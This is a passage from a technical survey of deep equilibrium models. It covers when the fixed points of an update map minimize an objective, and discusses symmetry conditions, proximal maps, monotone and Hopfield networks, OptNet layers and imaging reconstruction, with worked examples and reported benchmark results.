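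More iterations help when a model's state is still approaching a solution, but escaping a wrong fixed point requires a new starting state or a perturbation. Huang, Geng and Kolter trained a TRM-style model from random starting states, with a little noise in every update, to make correct fixed points easier to reach. On Sudoku-Extreme, it solved 86.4% of the puzzles after 16 rounds, the number used in training, and 93.0% after 64. Running 64 rounds from each of 128 random starts and selecting one answer raised this to 99.8%.

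Glass and colleagues also found that their simplified version of TRM improved with more rounds, from 91.2% at 16 to 96.7% at 64. Neither model shows the internalization seen in the Attractor language models. Both lack a large backbone that could propose the answer at once, so they have to reach it through repeated updates.

One way to choose among several runs is to take the one with the smallest residual. In the model that Huang, Geng and Kolter trained with random starts and noise, this worked at least as well as a majority vote. In the standard TRM it could do worse, because some runs converged well to incorrect answers. A small residual is evidence of a correct answer only if training has made the two correlated, and even then it doesn't prove that a particular solution is correct. This hardly matters for Sudoku, since anyone can check the finished grid against the rules.

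## When a fixed point is also the solution of an optimization problem

Ren and Liu suspected that HRM's updates implicitly reduce something like the number of repeated digits in a Sudoku. For any update map, we can ask whether repeating it minimizes some function. If the map is smooth, its Jacobian shows whether each update is a step of gradient descent, but this is a narrower question than whether the fixed point solves an optimization problem. Some maps don't follow a gradient and still converge to the best solution, and in a trivial sense every fixed point minimizes some function.

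### The symmetry condition

Hold the input fixed and write the update map as $f(z)$. Gradient descent moves the state against the gradient of an energy function $E$, so with a step size of 1 it is the map

$$f(z) = z - \nabla E(z).$$

An update $f$ is a gradient step exactly when the difference $h(z) = z - f(z)$ is the gradient of some function $E$. A different step size only rescales $E$.

If such an $E$ exists and has continuous second derivatives, the derivative of $h_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is the second derivative of $E$ with respect to $z_i$ and $z_j$. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this equals the derivative of $h_j$ with respect to $z_i$, and the Jacobian of $h$ is symmetric. That Jacobian is $I - J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the update map, so $J$ must also be symmetric at every state.

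The converse needs an assumption about the domain. Let $f$ be continuously differentiable on an open convex set of states that contains the origin, and let $J$ be symmetric everywhere on it. We can then build the energy by adding up $h$ along the straight line from the origin to $z$:

$$E(z) = \int_0^1 z^\top h(tz)\,dt.$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i} = \int_0^1 \Big[h_i(tz) + t\sum_j z_j \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial z_i}(tz)\Big]dt.$$

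By symmetry, we can replace $\partial h_j/\partial z_i$ with $\partial h_i/\partial z_j$. The expression in brackets is then the derivative of $t\,h_i(tz)$ with respect to $t$, so the integral equals $h_i(z)$, as required. This result is called Poincaré's lemma. *A characterization of proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) uses it for a related condition discussed below.

If the domain has a hole, a symmetric Jacobian doesn't guarantee that $h$ is a gradient. On the plane without the origin, the field $h(z) = (-z_2, z_1)/\|z\|^2$ has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere, but its line integral around one full circle about the origin is $2\pi$. If $h$ were the gradient of some $E$, this integral would be the change in $E$ between a point and itself, which is zero. Continuous maps whose Jacobian doesn't exist everywhere, such as those built from ReLU, are also gradient steps exactly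 when the line integral of $h$ around every closed path is zero.

### Two linear maps that differ by one sign

For the linear map $f(z) = Az + x$, the Jacobian is $A$ at every state. If $A$ is symmetric, the energy is

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top(I - A)z - x^\top z,$$

because its gradient is $(I - A)z - x$, which equals $z - f(z)$. If the eigenvalues of $A$ also lie between −1 and 1, those of $I - A$ lie between 0 and 2. The energy is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and plain iteration converges to it. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each pass multiplies the error by $\lambda$ and the excess energy by $\lambda^2$.

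Now compare two matrices:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first is symmetric with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. The second turns a vector by a quarter turn and halves it. With $x = (1, 0)$, the fixed points are $(4/3, 2/3)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$, and plain iteration from zero goes as follows:

| Pass | State with $A_1$ | Distance to fixed point | Energy above minimum | State with $A_2$ | Distance to fixed point |
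|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.491 | 0.667 | (0, 0) | 0.894 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.745 | 0.167 | (1, 0) | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.373 | 0.042 | (1, 0.5) | 0.224 |
| 3 | (1.25, 0.5) | 0.186 | 0.010 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.112 |

Both maps halve the distance at every pass, and both start with the same three states. But the second one spirals into its fixed point, and no function has $z - f(z)$ as its gradient. To check this directly, take

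$$h(z) = (z_1 + 0.5z_2 - 1,\; z_2 - 0.5z_1)$$

and add it up counterclockwise around the square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The four sides contribute −0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. An energy with this gradient would have to be lower by 1 after the trip around the square than at its start, although both are the same point.

The gradient of a function depends on how one measures lengths and angles, so a map can fail the symmetry test merely because of the units chosen. The matrix with rows (0, 0.25) and (1, 0) isn't symmetric, but it becomes $A_1$ if we measure the second coordinate in units twice as large. No choice of inner product makes the rotation $A_2$ symmetric, because a matrix that is symmetric with respect to some inner product has only real eigenvalues, and those of $A_2$ are $0.5i$ and $-0.5i$.

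Trained networks seem closer to the second case. Fernando and Guitchounts computed averaged layer Jacobians and found that nearly all their eigenvalues came in complex pairs. If a layer were a gradient step with respect to one fixed inner product, its averaged Jacobian would have only real eigenvalues.

### Objectives that every convergent system has

The spiral does steadily reduce a quantity, its distance from the fixed point. Similar quantities exist for every map that converges.

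The squared distance $\|z - z^*\|^2$ falls at every pass if the map is a contraction. If the map isn't a contraction but nearby states still converge geometrically, the distance may rise at first, as it did for the earlier Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). A small change repairs this. Add up the squared distances of the current state and all the states that follow it:

$$V(z) = \|z - z^*\|^2 + \|f(z) - z^*\|^2 + \|f(f(z)) - z^*\|^2 + \cdots$$

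One pass removes the first term, so $V$ falls by exactly $\|z - z^*\|^2$.

$V$ is a Lyapunov function, which means that near the fixed point it has its lowest value only at that point and never increases as the state moves. It is strict if it decreases everywhere except at the fixed point. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) restates the classical theorem that, in continuous time, states which start close enough to the fixed point stay close if there is a Lyapunov function, and converge to it if that function is strict. A Lyapunov function is a valuable proof of stability when it can be found without solving the system.

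A Lyapunov function makes a poor objective because the same motion can be gradient descent on many different functions. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) notes that a convergent system in continuous time always has a smooth Lyapunov function, and that the motion becomes gradient descent on that function, except at the fixed point, if length is measured in a suitable way at each state. The paper's example is a state $z$ that moves at velocity $-z$, with the function $z^4$. The slope of this function is $4z^3$, and dividing it by $4z^2$ gives the right speed except at zero. With a different divisor, $z^2$ or $z^6$ would have worked equally well, so the motion doesn't single out any of them as its objective.

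Plain iteration doesn't generally follow the direction of steepest descent on the squared residual, $\|f(z) - z\|^2$, even though for a contraction this quantity falls at every pass. One can compute the squared residual without knowing the fixed point. In the rotation example, it is 1.25 times the squared distance to the fixed point, so steepest descent would head straight for that point. Plain iteration always moves at an angle of about 27 degrees to that direction.

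The squared distance and the squared residual are uninformative as objectives because we can only define them using the solution or the update map. Whatever the fixed point is, it minimizes them. If HRM settles on an incorrect Sudoku solution, its state still minimizes both. The number of repeated digits comes from the rules of Sudoku instead, so it can be above zero at a fixed point, and we could discover that HRM fails to minimize it.

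Some energies exist only if the update map's Jacobian is symmetric. We compute such an energy from the map, but most maps don't have one, so we learn something about a map by finding that it does.

### A network that descends its squared residual

One recent model does run gradient descent on a squared residual. Predictive coding is a learning method modelled on the brain, in which each layer has its own state and a prediction of that state computed from another layer. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, connect a few such layers in a loop. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors,

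$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2,$$

and the states follow its gradient downhill. When every error is zero, each layer agrees with the one before it all the way around the loop, so the state is a fixed point of the DEQ built from the same layers. Salvatori and Forasassi prove that if every layer in the loop is a contraction, this is the only place where the descent can stop.

Without this assumption, gradient descent and plain iteration can reach different fixed points. For the map $\tanh(2z)$, starting from 0.1, gradient descent on $\frac{1}{2}(z - \tanh(2z))^2$ converges to the fixed point at 0, as Newton's method did, while plain iteration converges to a nonzero fixed point.

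A network with an energy can also be trained by equilibrium propagation. This method lets the network settle, adds a small multiple $\beta$ of the loss to the energy, and lets the network settle again. Comparing how the energy depends on the weights at the two resting states gives an estimate of the implicit gradient, without solving the linear backward equation. For example, for the scalar map $az + x$ with $a = 0.5$, $x = 1$, a target of 3 and a loss of half the squared error, the exact gradient with respect to $a$ is −4. With $\beta = 0.01$, the resting state moves from 2 to about 2.038, and the comparison gives an estimate of −3.92.

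With 8.7 million parameters, the looped network reached a perplexity of 110.8 on WikiText-103, compared with 112.6 for a DEQ of the same design. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the perplexities were 13.0 and 13.3. Both models trained on only 48 million tokens, so these results test the method at small scale.

The network minimizes an energy that only measures whether the state is consistent with the layers. This energy is zero at every fixed point, so in the Sudoku experiments it could not be used to recognize a correct answer. Salvatori and Forasassi instead ran the network on 1,024 relabelled versions of each puzzle and kept the answer with the most confident output, which raised accuracy from 68.2% to 97.2%. A DEQ that reached the same fixed points by plain iteration would give the same answers without descending the energy's gradient.

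### Shortest paths without a gradient

The opposite case is a map that follows no gradient but has a clear objective. Take a graph with three nodes and three one-way roads: from $s$ to $a$ with length 1, from $s$ to $b$ with length 4, and from $a$ to $b$ with length 2. To find the distances from $s$, keep an estimate for each node and repeat the update

$$d_s \leftarrow 0, \qquad d_a \leftarrow d_s + 1, \qquad d_b \leftarrow \min(d_s + 4,\; d_a + 2),$$

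computing all new values from the old ones. If the estimates start at 0 for $s$ and infinity for the others, the first pass gives (0, 1, 4), the second gives (0, 1, 3), and further passes change nothing. This is the Bellman–Ford algorithm.

The fixed point solves the problem of finding the shortest route from $s$ to each node, which we can state without mentioning the update. For $b$, the direct road has length 4 and the route through $a$ has length 3, so the answer is 3.

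Yet the update isn't a gradient step. Where the route through $a$ is shorter, the new value of $d_b$ increases one-for-one with the old value of $d_a$, but the new value of $d_a$ doesn't depend on $d_b$, so the Jacobian isn't symmetric. It isn't symmetric in any other inner product either, because its eigenvalues are all zero and the only such matrix that is symmetric in some inner product is the zero matrix.

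The problem can also be written as a linear program, which asks for the largest $d_a + d_b$ such that no road offers a shortcut:

$$d_s = 0, \quad d_a \le d_s + 1, \quad d_b \le d_s + 4, \quad d_b \le d_a + 2.$$

Its solution is again 1 and 3. The program's objective is to maximize the sum, but the updates lower it from 5 to 4, approaching the solution through estimates that violate a constraint.

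A fixed point is also the optimum only under certain conditions. Suppose the only road from $s$ leads to $a$ and has length 5, and roads of length zero connect $a$ and $b$ in both directions. The shortest distances from $s$ to $a$ and $b$ are both 5, and the updates find them if the estimates start at infinity. If both estimates start at 0, however, they stay there, because each update adds zero to the other node's estimate. This can't happen if all road lengths are strictly positive.

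Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli (2024) trained an equilibrium model on such problems in *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner*. They reasoned that once an algorithm like this has found the optimal distances, further iterations leave them unchanged, so a network could solve for that state directly instead of imitating each step. *Deep Equilibrium Models For Algorithmic Reasoning*, a blog post on the same idea, adds that networks on the standard benchmark are normally given the number of steps to take.

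The model was trained on graphs of 8 to 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64. For each node, it had to predict the previous node on the shortest path from the start. The loss compared only the final output with the right answer. The model was correct for 97.5% of the nodes, about the same as a recurrent network with the same update (97.0%). On sorting, it scored 85.3% and the recurrent network 63.2%. On Floyd–Warshall, an algorithm for the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, both scored only about 53%.

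In the first task, the fixed point usually encodes the solution of an optimization problem, even though nobody wrote an objective into the network. The Floyd–Warshall result shows that an equilibrium model can be trained on an optimization problem and still have a fixed point that doesn't solve that problem.

### Proximal maps

Some maps solve a small optimization problem at every step. The proximal map of a function $\varphi$ takes a state $y$ to the best compromise between staying close to $y$ and making $\varphi$ small:

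$$\mathrm{prox}_\varphi(y) = \arg\min_u \Big\{\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - y\|^2 + \varphi(u)\Big\}.$$

If $\varphi$ is the absolute value of a single number, the proximal map moves the number one unit towards zero, stopping if it reaches zero, so it takes 3 to 2 and 0.4 to 0. If $\varphi$ is zero for nonnegative numbers and infinite for negative ones, the proximal map is ReLU.

When $\varphi$ is convex, the fixed points of its proximal map are exactly its minimizers. At a fixed point $y$, the proximal objective is smallest at $u = y$. The squared distance has zero slope there, so $\varphi$ can't slope downward in any direction.

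Jean-Jacques Moreau proved that a map defined for every state is the proximal map of a convex function $\varphi$ if and only if it is the gradient of a second convex function and never increases the distance between two states. This is the form of the result that Gribonval and Nikolova give. The function $\varphi$ may be infinite at some points but not everywhere, and its value at a point may not exceed the limit of its values nearby. Where the second function has kinks, a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches the function from below, replaces the gradient. For a continuously differentiable map, the conditions require the Jacobian to be symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

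This condition is stricter than the one for a gradient step. The map with $A_1$ above is a gradient descent step, but it is not a proximal map because it has an eigenvalue of −0.5. Averaging it with the identity map gives a proximal map with eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25.

Gribonval and Nikolova show that dropping the condition on distances gives the proximal maps of functions that may not be convex. The fixed points of these maps may not minimize those functions. For example, $2y$ is the proximal map of $\varphi(u) = -u^2/4$, and its fixed point at 0 maximizes $\varphi$.

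The Jacobian of a scalar function of one variable has a single entry, so it is always symmetric. Combettes and Pesquet (2018) use this in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* to show that many common activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, are proximal maps of convex functions. Combining an activation with a weight matrix, or one proximal map with another, usually gives a map that is not proximal. For example, projecting the plane onto the horizontal axis and projecting it onto the diagonal are both proximal maps, but projecting onto the diagonal and then onto the horizontal axis has a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), which is not symmetric.

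### Optimization Induced Equilibrium Networks

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, restore the property by using the same weight matrix twice:

$$f(z, x) = W^\top \sigma(Wz + Ux + b).$$

The update's Jacobian is $W^\top D W$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of $\sigma$'s slopes, so the Jacobian is symmetric for any $W$. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1 and $W$ doesn't stretch any vector, the Jacobian's eigenvalues also lie between 0 and 1. By Moreau's theorem, the update is then the proximal map of a convex function, and the model's fixed points minimize that function. Xie and colleagues call the model OptEq.

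With ReLU, we can write an energy for the same fixed points by integrating $z - f(z, x)$:

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + Ux + b)\|^2.$$

If the state is a single number, with $W = 0.8$ and $Ux + b = 1$, the update near the fixed point is $0.64z + 0.8$, so the fixed point is $z \approx 2.22$. The energy falls from −0.5 at $z = 0$ to its minimum of about −1.39 at this fixed point.

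For their larger models, Xie and colleagues apply several such layers in each pass. The combined update is generally not proximal, but with two layers the fixed point still solves a convex problem. Let $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be the convex functions of the two layers. The states $z_1$ and $z_2$ after each layer minimize

$$\varphi_1(z_1) + \varphi_2(z_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_1 - z_2\|^2.$$

The first layer minimizes the objective over $z_1$ with $z_2$ held fixed, and the second minimizes it over $z_2$ with $z_1$ held fixed. If both layers are projections onto convex sets, the states settle at a pair of points, one in each set, that are as close together as possible.

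This stops working with three layers. The first layer takes the third state as input, the second takes the first, and the third takes the second. Each state is drawn towards the one before it but not the one after it, so no shared distance term produces all three updates. Combettes and Pesquet cite a proof that for repeated projections onto three or more convex sets, no function exists whose minimizers are always the states where the process settles. For this reason, Xie and colleagues' statement that one can still loosely treat the fixed point as a minimizer seems too generous.

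Each of their layers mixes a share $\alpha$ of the new state with the old one. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the order of the layers stops mattering and the fixed point is again the exact solution of a convex problem.

On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues compared OptEq models with five layers per pass with the monotone networks of Winston and Kolter:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 172,000 | 74.1% |
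| Monotone network | 854,000 | 82.5% |
| OptEq | 162,000 | 85.7% |
| OptEq, with a penalty on the features | 162,000 | 87.4% |
| OptEq, large | 1.4 million | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, an ordinary image network | 10 million | 92.9% |

These are good results for small models, but they are weak evidence that the optimization problem helps, because OptEq applies five convolutions per pass and the monotone networks apply one. The exact result also doesn't hold for five layers, except in the limit of small $\alpha$, where accuracy was poor. A slightly larger model without a penalty reached 87.4% accuracy with $\alpha$ at 0.8 and 58.4% with $\alpha$ at 0.01. The low figure may only reflect slow convergence, since the model ran for 20 passes, which at $\alpha = 0.01$ would cover less than two-thirds of the distance to the target even if all the layers pointed to the same target.

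The theory also suggests a way to change the model by adding a term to the objective, which corresponds to adding a layer. When Xie and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the features and strengthened it, the features' average size fell from above 5 to 0.34, while accuracy stayed between 86.4% and 87.7%. The theory predicts this, but a layer that shrinks its input would make the features smaller in almost any network.

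### Monotone operator networks and Hopfield networks

Monotone networks have a unique fixed point, and convex optimization supplies their solvers, so it is tempting to assume that they minimize something. Winston and Kolter show that their fixed points satisfy a different kind of condition. Write the activation σ as the proximal map of a convex function $\varphi$. Then $z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$ holds exactly when

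$$0 \in (I - W)z - (Ux + b) + \partial\varphi(z),$$

where $\partial\varphi(z)$ is the set of slopes of $\varphi$ at $z$, which can contain more than one value at a kink. Such a condition is called an inclusion. It asks for a state at which the terms can cancel, whether or not their sum is the slope of any function.

If $W$ is symmetric, the sum is a slope, and the fixed point minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}z^\top(I - W)z - (Ux + b)^\top z + \varphi(z).$$

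The parametrization of monotone networks, however, includes the term $B - B^\top$, which makes $W$ asymmetric unless $B$ is symmetric. This term cancels in the function above, but the fixed point depends on it, so the fixed point can differ from the function's minimum. This happens in the rotation example, where $A_2$ satisfies the monotone condition with $m = 1$. With ReLU and $x = (1, 0)$, the fixed point is still (0.8, 0.4), but the function becomes $\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - z_1$ for nonnegative states and has its minimum at (1, 0).

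Combettes and Pesquet reach the same conclusion for a wider class of networks that repeat a group of layers. The limit of these repetitions solves a variational inequality, which is another name for this kind of condition. In the symmetric case, the limit also minimizes a function, but they call this case "rather restrictive".

Hopfield networks fall into the symmetric case. They consist of units with the value 1 or −1, and each unit takes the sign of a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the energy for symmetric connections:

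$$E(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^\top W z - b^\top z.$$

Suppose that no unit connects to itself and that unit $i$ changes by $\Delta z_i$ while the others stay fixed. The energy then changes by

$$\Delta E = -\Delta z_i\Big(\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} + W_{ji})\,z_j + b_i\Big).$$

The update rule uses $W_{ij}$ alone. If $W$ is symmetric, the average in the formula equals $W_{ij}$, so the unit moves towards the sign of the bracket and the energy can't rise. Without symmetry, the unit responds to a different sum from the one the energy depends on. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2 and unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, updating them in turn takes the state from (1, 1) through (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) back to (1, 1). Because the state returns to where it started, no function of it can decrease at every step.

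Even with symmetric weights, convergence can depend on whether the units update together or one at a time. If two units copy each other and start at (1, −1), updating both at once makes them swap values forever, while updating one at a time makes them agree after a single change.

The energy of a network with continuous states, which Almeida used, has an extra term for the activation function. For $\tanh(2z)$ it is

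$$E(z) = z\,\mathrm{artanh}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - z^2) - z^2.$$

The energy's slope, $\mathrm{artanh}(z) - 2z$, is zero exactly at the three fixed points. The two attracting ones are minima with an energy of about −0.33, and the repelling one at 0 is a local maximum. With several units, the map $\tanh(Wz + b)$ usually has an asymmetric Jacobian even if $W$ is symmetric, because each row is multiplied by a different slope of tanh. Its updates are then not ordinary gradient steps, but its fixed points are still the points where the energy has zero slope.

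### Fixed points as equilibria of games

The rotation map has no energy, but we can treat each of its coordinates as a player in a game. Player 1 chooses $z_1$ to minimize $\frac{1}{2}z_1^2 + \frac{1}{2}z_1 z_2 - z_1$, and player 2 chooses $z_2$ to minimize $\frac{1}{2}z_2^2 - \frac{1}{2}z_1 z_2$. The best choices are $z_1 = 1 - 0.5z_2$ and $z_2 = 0.5z_1$, which together are the update map. Its fixed point, (0.8, 0.4), is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can reduce their cost by changing only their own choice. The players' total cost is lowest at a different point, (1, 0).

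The same point also solves a min-max problem, in which one player tries to lower and the other to raise the function

$$\tfrac{1}{2}z_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_1 z_2 - z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_2^2.$$

*A neural network approach to learning solutions* (2024) notes that classical numerical methods typically treat such problems as variational inequalities with monotone operators, the same framework that monotone networks use.

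Describing a fixed point in terms of a game can be as uninformative as describing it with a Lyapunov function. For any smooth update map $f$, we can treat each coordinate $z_i$ as one player's choice and define that player's cost by integrating $z_i - f_i(z)$ over $z_i$ alone. At every fixed point, each player's cost then has zero slope in that player's own choice. The description is informative when the costs are specified independently of the update map, as in the implicit layers that Winston and Kolter mention, which solve a two-player game given in advance.

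## Layers that solve an optimization problem written into the network

With most equilibrium models, we have to start from the update map and work out whether its fixed point minimizes anything. Some architectures begin with the optimization problem, and their output is its solution, or is meant to be. They differ in who supplies the objective:

- A designer-written objective is complete before training. For example, a layer could return the number $z$ that minimizes $\frac{1}{2}(z - x)^2 + z^2$.
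- A learned objective has a form that the designer chose and parameters that training sets. In the example, $cz^2$ could replace $z^2$, with $c$ as a weight.
- A reconstructed objective appears in neither the design nor the computation. Repeating the map $0.5z + 1$ lowers the function $\frac{1}{4}z^2 - z$, which we find by integrating $z - f(z)$, but the network never evaluates this function and nobody chose it.

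Real systems often mix these, for instance by combining a fixed cost with learned constraints.

### Quadratic programs as layers

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer whose output solves a quadratic program:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b,\quad Gz \le h.$$

The variables are the entries of the layer's output $z$. The designer fixes the form, a quadratic objective with linear constraints, and requires that $Q$ have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. Each of $Q$, $q$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$ can be a constant, a trained weight or the output of an earlier layer.

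To turn the program into equations, we give each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint pushes on the solution. With multipliers $\nu$ for the equalities and $\lambda \ge 0$ for the inequalities, the solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

$$Qz + q + A^\top\nu + G^\top\lambda = 0, \qquad Az = b, \qquad \lambda_i\,(Gz - h)_i = 0 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

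together with the inequalities themselves. The first equation balances the slope of the cost against the pushes of the constraints. The last one allows an inequality to push only when $z$ is exactly at its limit. For a convex program like this one, any $z$ that meets the conditions is optimal, so they have the same role here as $z = f(z, x)$ has in a DEQ.

The smallest useful case has one variable and one constraint: minimize $\frac{1}{2}z^2 - xz$ subject to $z \le h$. The KKT equations are

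$$z - x + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda(z - h) = 0.$$

If $x = 3$ and $h = 2$, the unconstrained minimum is at $z = 3$, but the constraint limits $z$ to 2, and the multiplier is $\lambda = 1$. If $x = 1$ and $h$ is still 2, the solution is $z = 1$ and the multiplier is zero. The layer returns the smaller of $x$ and $h$.

To train through the layer, Amos and Kolter use implicit differentiation on the KKT equations instead of a fixed-point equation. In the example this gives

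$$dz - dx + d\lambda = 0, \qquad (z - h)\,d\lambda + \lambda\,(dz - dh) = 0.$$

For $x = 3$, $z - h = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, so $dz = dh$ and the output changes with the limit $h$ but not with $x$. For $x = 1$, the second equation forces $d\lambda = 0$, so $dz = dx$. If $x = 3$ and the correct output is 2.5, gradient descent will raise $h$, but any earlier layer that computed $x$ receives a gradient of zero. At $x = h = 2$, the second equation becomes $0 = 0$ and the derivative is not unique. Amos and Kolter prove that such points are exceptional if $Q$ has only positive eigenvalues and the rows of $A$ are independent.

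The backward pass adds little computation, because the forward solver has already factored nearly the same matrix that the gradient needs. The forward pass is slow, because its time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, whereas an ordinary layer's grows with the square. Amos and Kolter wrote a solver that handles a whole batch on a graphics processor. It solved 128 programs with 100 variables each in 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for Gurobi, a commercial solver. They put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) puts it at about 100 and proposes a different solver for larger programs.

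### Learning the constraints of a small Sudoku

Their main demonstration was Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid, represented as a vector of 64 numbers, one for each possible digit in each cell. In this form the rules are linear equations. For example, the four numbers for one cell must sum to 1, as must the four numbers for the digit 3 in any row.

Amos and Kolter did not give the layer these equations, so it had to learn its equality constraints from 9,000 puzzles with their solutions. They wrote the cost themselves, setting $Q$ to 0.1 times the identity and putting the given digits into $q$, and they required all 64 numbers to be nonnegative. Nearly all the knowledge of the game therefore had to be in the learned constraints.

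On 1,000 new puzzles, the layer did much better than a network of ten convolutional layers with 512 filters each, which fitted the training puzzles but did not generalize well. The layer learned most of the constraints within three passes through the training data. These results are good evidence that the form of the problem helped, since linear constraints suit Sudoku unusually well. The learned matrix may not contain the rules as a person would write them, because many matrices describe the same constraints. For example, multiplying an equation by a nonzero number leaves the constraint unchanged. Amos and Kolter say that this freedom makes the layers harder to tune.

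Errors also arise differently here than in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which could settle on a wrong grid even though a correct state existed elsewhere. With a positive definite $Q$, the quadratic program has only one minimum, and the solver finds it. A wrong answer therefore comes from the learned constraints or from rounding the 64 numbers to digits.

A second experiment shows how much it can help if the designer writes more of the objective. The task was to remove noise from signals made of flat segments. Total variation denoising, a classical method, minimizes the distance to the noisy signal $y$ plus a penalty on jumps:

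$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - z\|^2 + \lambda\|Dz\|_1,$$

where $D$ takes differences between neighbouring values and the last term adds up their sizes. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The matrix $D$ can be a trained weight:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 29.8 |
| Total variation, with the best $\lambda$ | 16.5 |
| OptNet, $D$ learned from a random start | 53.3 |
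| OptNet, $D$ learned from the classical matrix | 14.4 |

Training from a random start produced a matrix much like the classical one, with neighbouring entries of opposite sign, but the resulting penalty was too strong. Starting from the known objective and adjusting it gave the best result.

### Image reconstruction with a known measurement

In medical imaging, part of the objective follows from physics. A scanner records measurements $x = Az + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is the image and the matrix $A$ describes the scanner. The image has to agree with the measurements, but often there are too few of them to determine it. If we measure only the sum of two pixels and get 4, then (2, 2) and (4, 0) fit equally well. The classical remedy is to add a regularizer $r$ that is small for plausible images:

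$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Az\|^2 + r(z).$$

A penalty on the difference between the two pixels, for example, would select (2, 2).

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, keep the first term and let a network $R$ take over the work of the regularizer. One version of their update map replaces the regularizer's gradient, and another replaces its proximal map:

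$$f(z, x) = z + \eta A^\top(x - Az) - \eta R(z), \qquad f(z, x) = R\big(z + \eta A^\top(x - Az)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The model iterates to a fixed point, which is an image, and training compares it with the true image. A third version follows ADMM, which splits the problem into two simpler ones and alternates between them.

At a fixed point of the first version, $A^\top(x - Az) = R(z)$, so the correction from the measurements cancels the correction from the network. Changes to the image that the scanner can't detect have no effect on the left side, so in those directions $R$ alone determines the result. With a quarter as many measurements as pixels, this applies to at least three-quarters of the directions.

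Whether the fixed point minimizes anything depends on $R$. The measurement term contributes a gradient, so the first version descends an objective exactly when $R$ is also a gradient, which requires a symmetric Jacobian. In the second version, if $R$ is the proximal map of a convex function $\varphi$, the fixed point minimizes $\eta$ times the measurement term plus $\varphi$. Gilton and colleagues use a standard denoising network for $R$ and don't enforce either property. They point out that some of the best denoisers others have used in such algorithms have no explicit regularizer but still work well. These models therefore have a measurement term written by the designer, but generally no complete objective that includes it.

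The iterations can converge even if they don't minimize an objective. Gilton and colleagues prove that the first version is a contraction if $\eta$ is small enough and $R(z) - z$ never magnifies differences by a factor of $1 + m$ or more, where $m$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$ and is zero for undersampled measurements. Their proof for the other two versions requires $m$ to be positive, so it doesn't cover undersampled measurements, though in practice the iterations still appeared to converge.

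They compared the equilibrium models with unrolled networks, which apply the same kind of update ten times, and with plug-and-play methods, which insert a denoiser trained separately from the measurement task. The results below are for the proximal version and are given in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio. An increase of one decibel means the mean squared error is about a fifth lower.

| Task | Plug-and-play | Unrolled | Equilibrium |
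|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring faces, high noise | 29.77 | 31.64 | 31.87 |
| Deblurring faces, low noise | 35.25 | 36.92 | 37.84 |
| Faces from a quarter of the measurements | 27.79 | 29.65 | 31.51 |
| Knee MRI, 8 times undersampled | 28.45 | 30.97 | 31.02 |
| Knee MRI, 4 times undersampled | 31.56 | 32.49 | 33.66 |

Across the three versions and five tasks, the equilibrium model scored higher than its unrolled counterpart in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the ADMM version on the more undersampled MRI task, where the equilibrium model scored 31.38 and the unrolled network 31.82. The equilibrium model also tolerates changes in the number of iterations, while the unrolled network gets worse with more or fewer than ten. However, the equilibrium model is slower. On the last task in the table, it took 1.17 seconds per image with Anderson acceleration, compared with 0.25 for the unrolled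 network.

### Optimizing the input and the state together

Many tasks require a search for the network's input, which the systems so far have taken as given. For example, one may want to find the code that makes an image generator produce a particular picture, or the small change to a photograph that makes a classifier fail. If the network is a DEQ, each gradient step on the input takes a lot of computation, because it requires one solve for the fixed point and another for the gradient.

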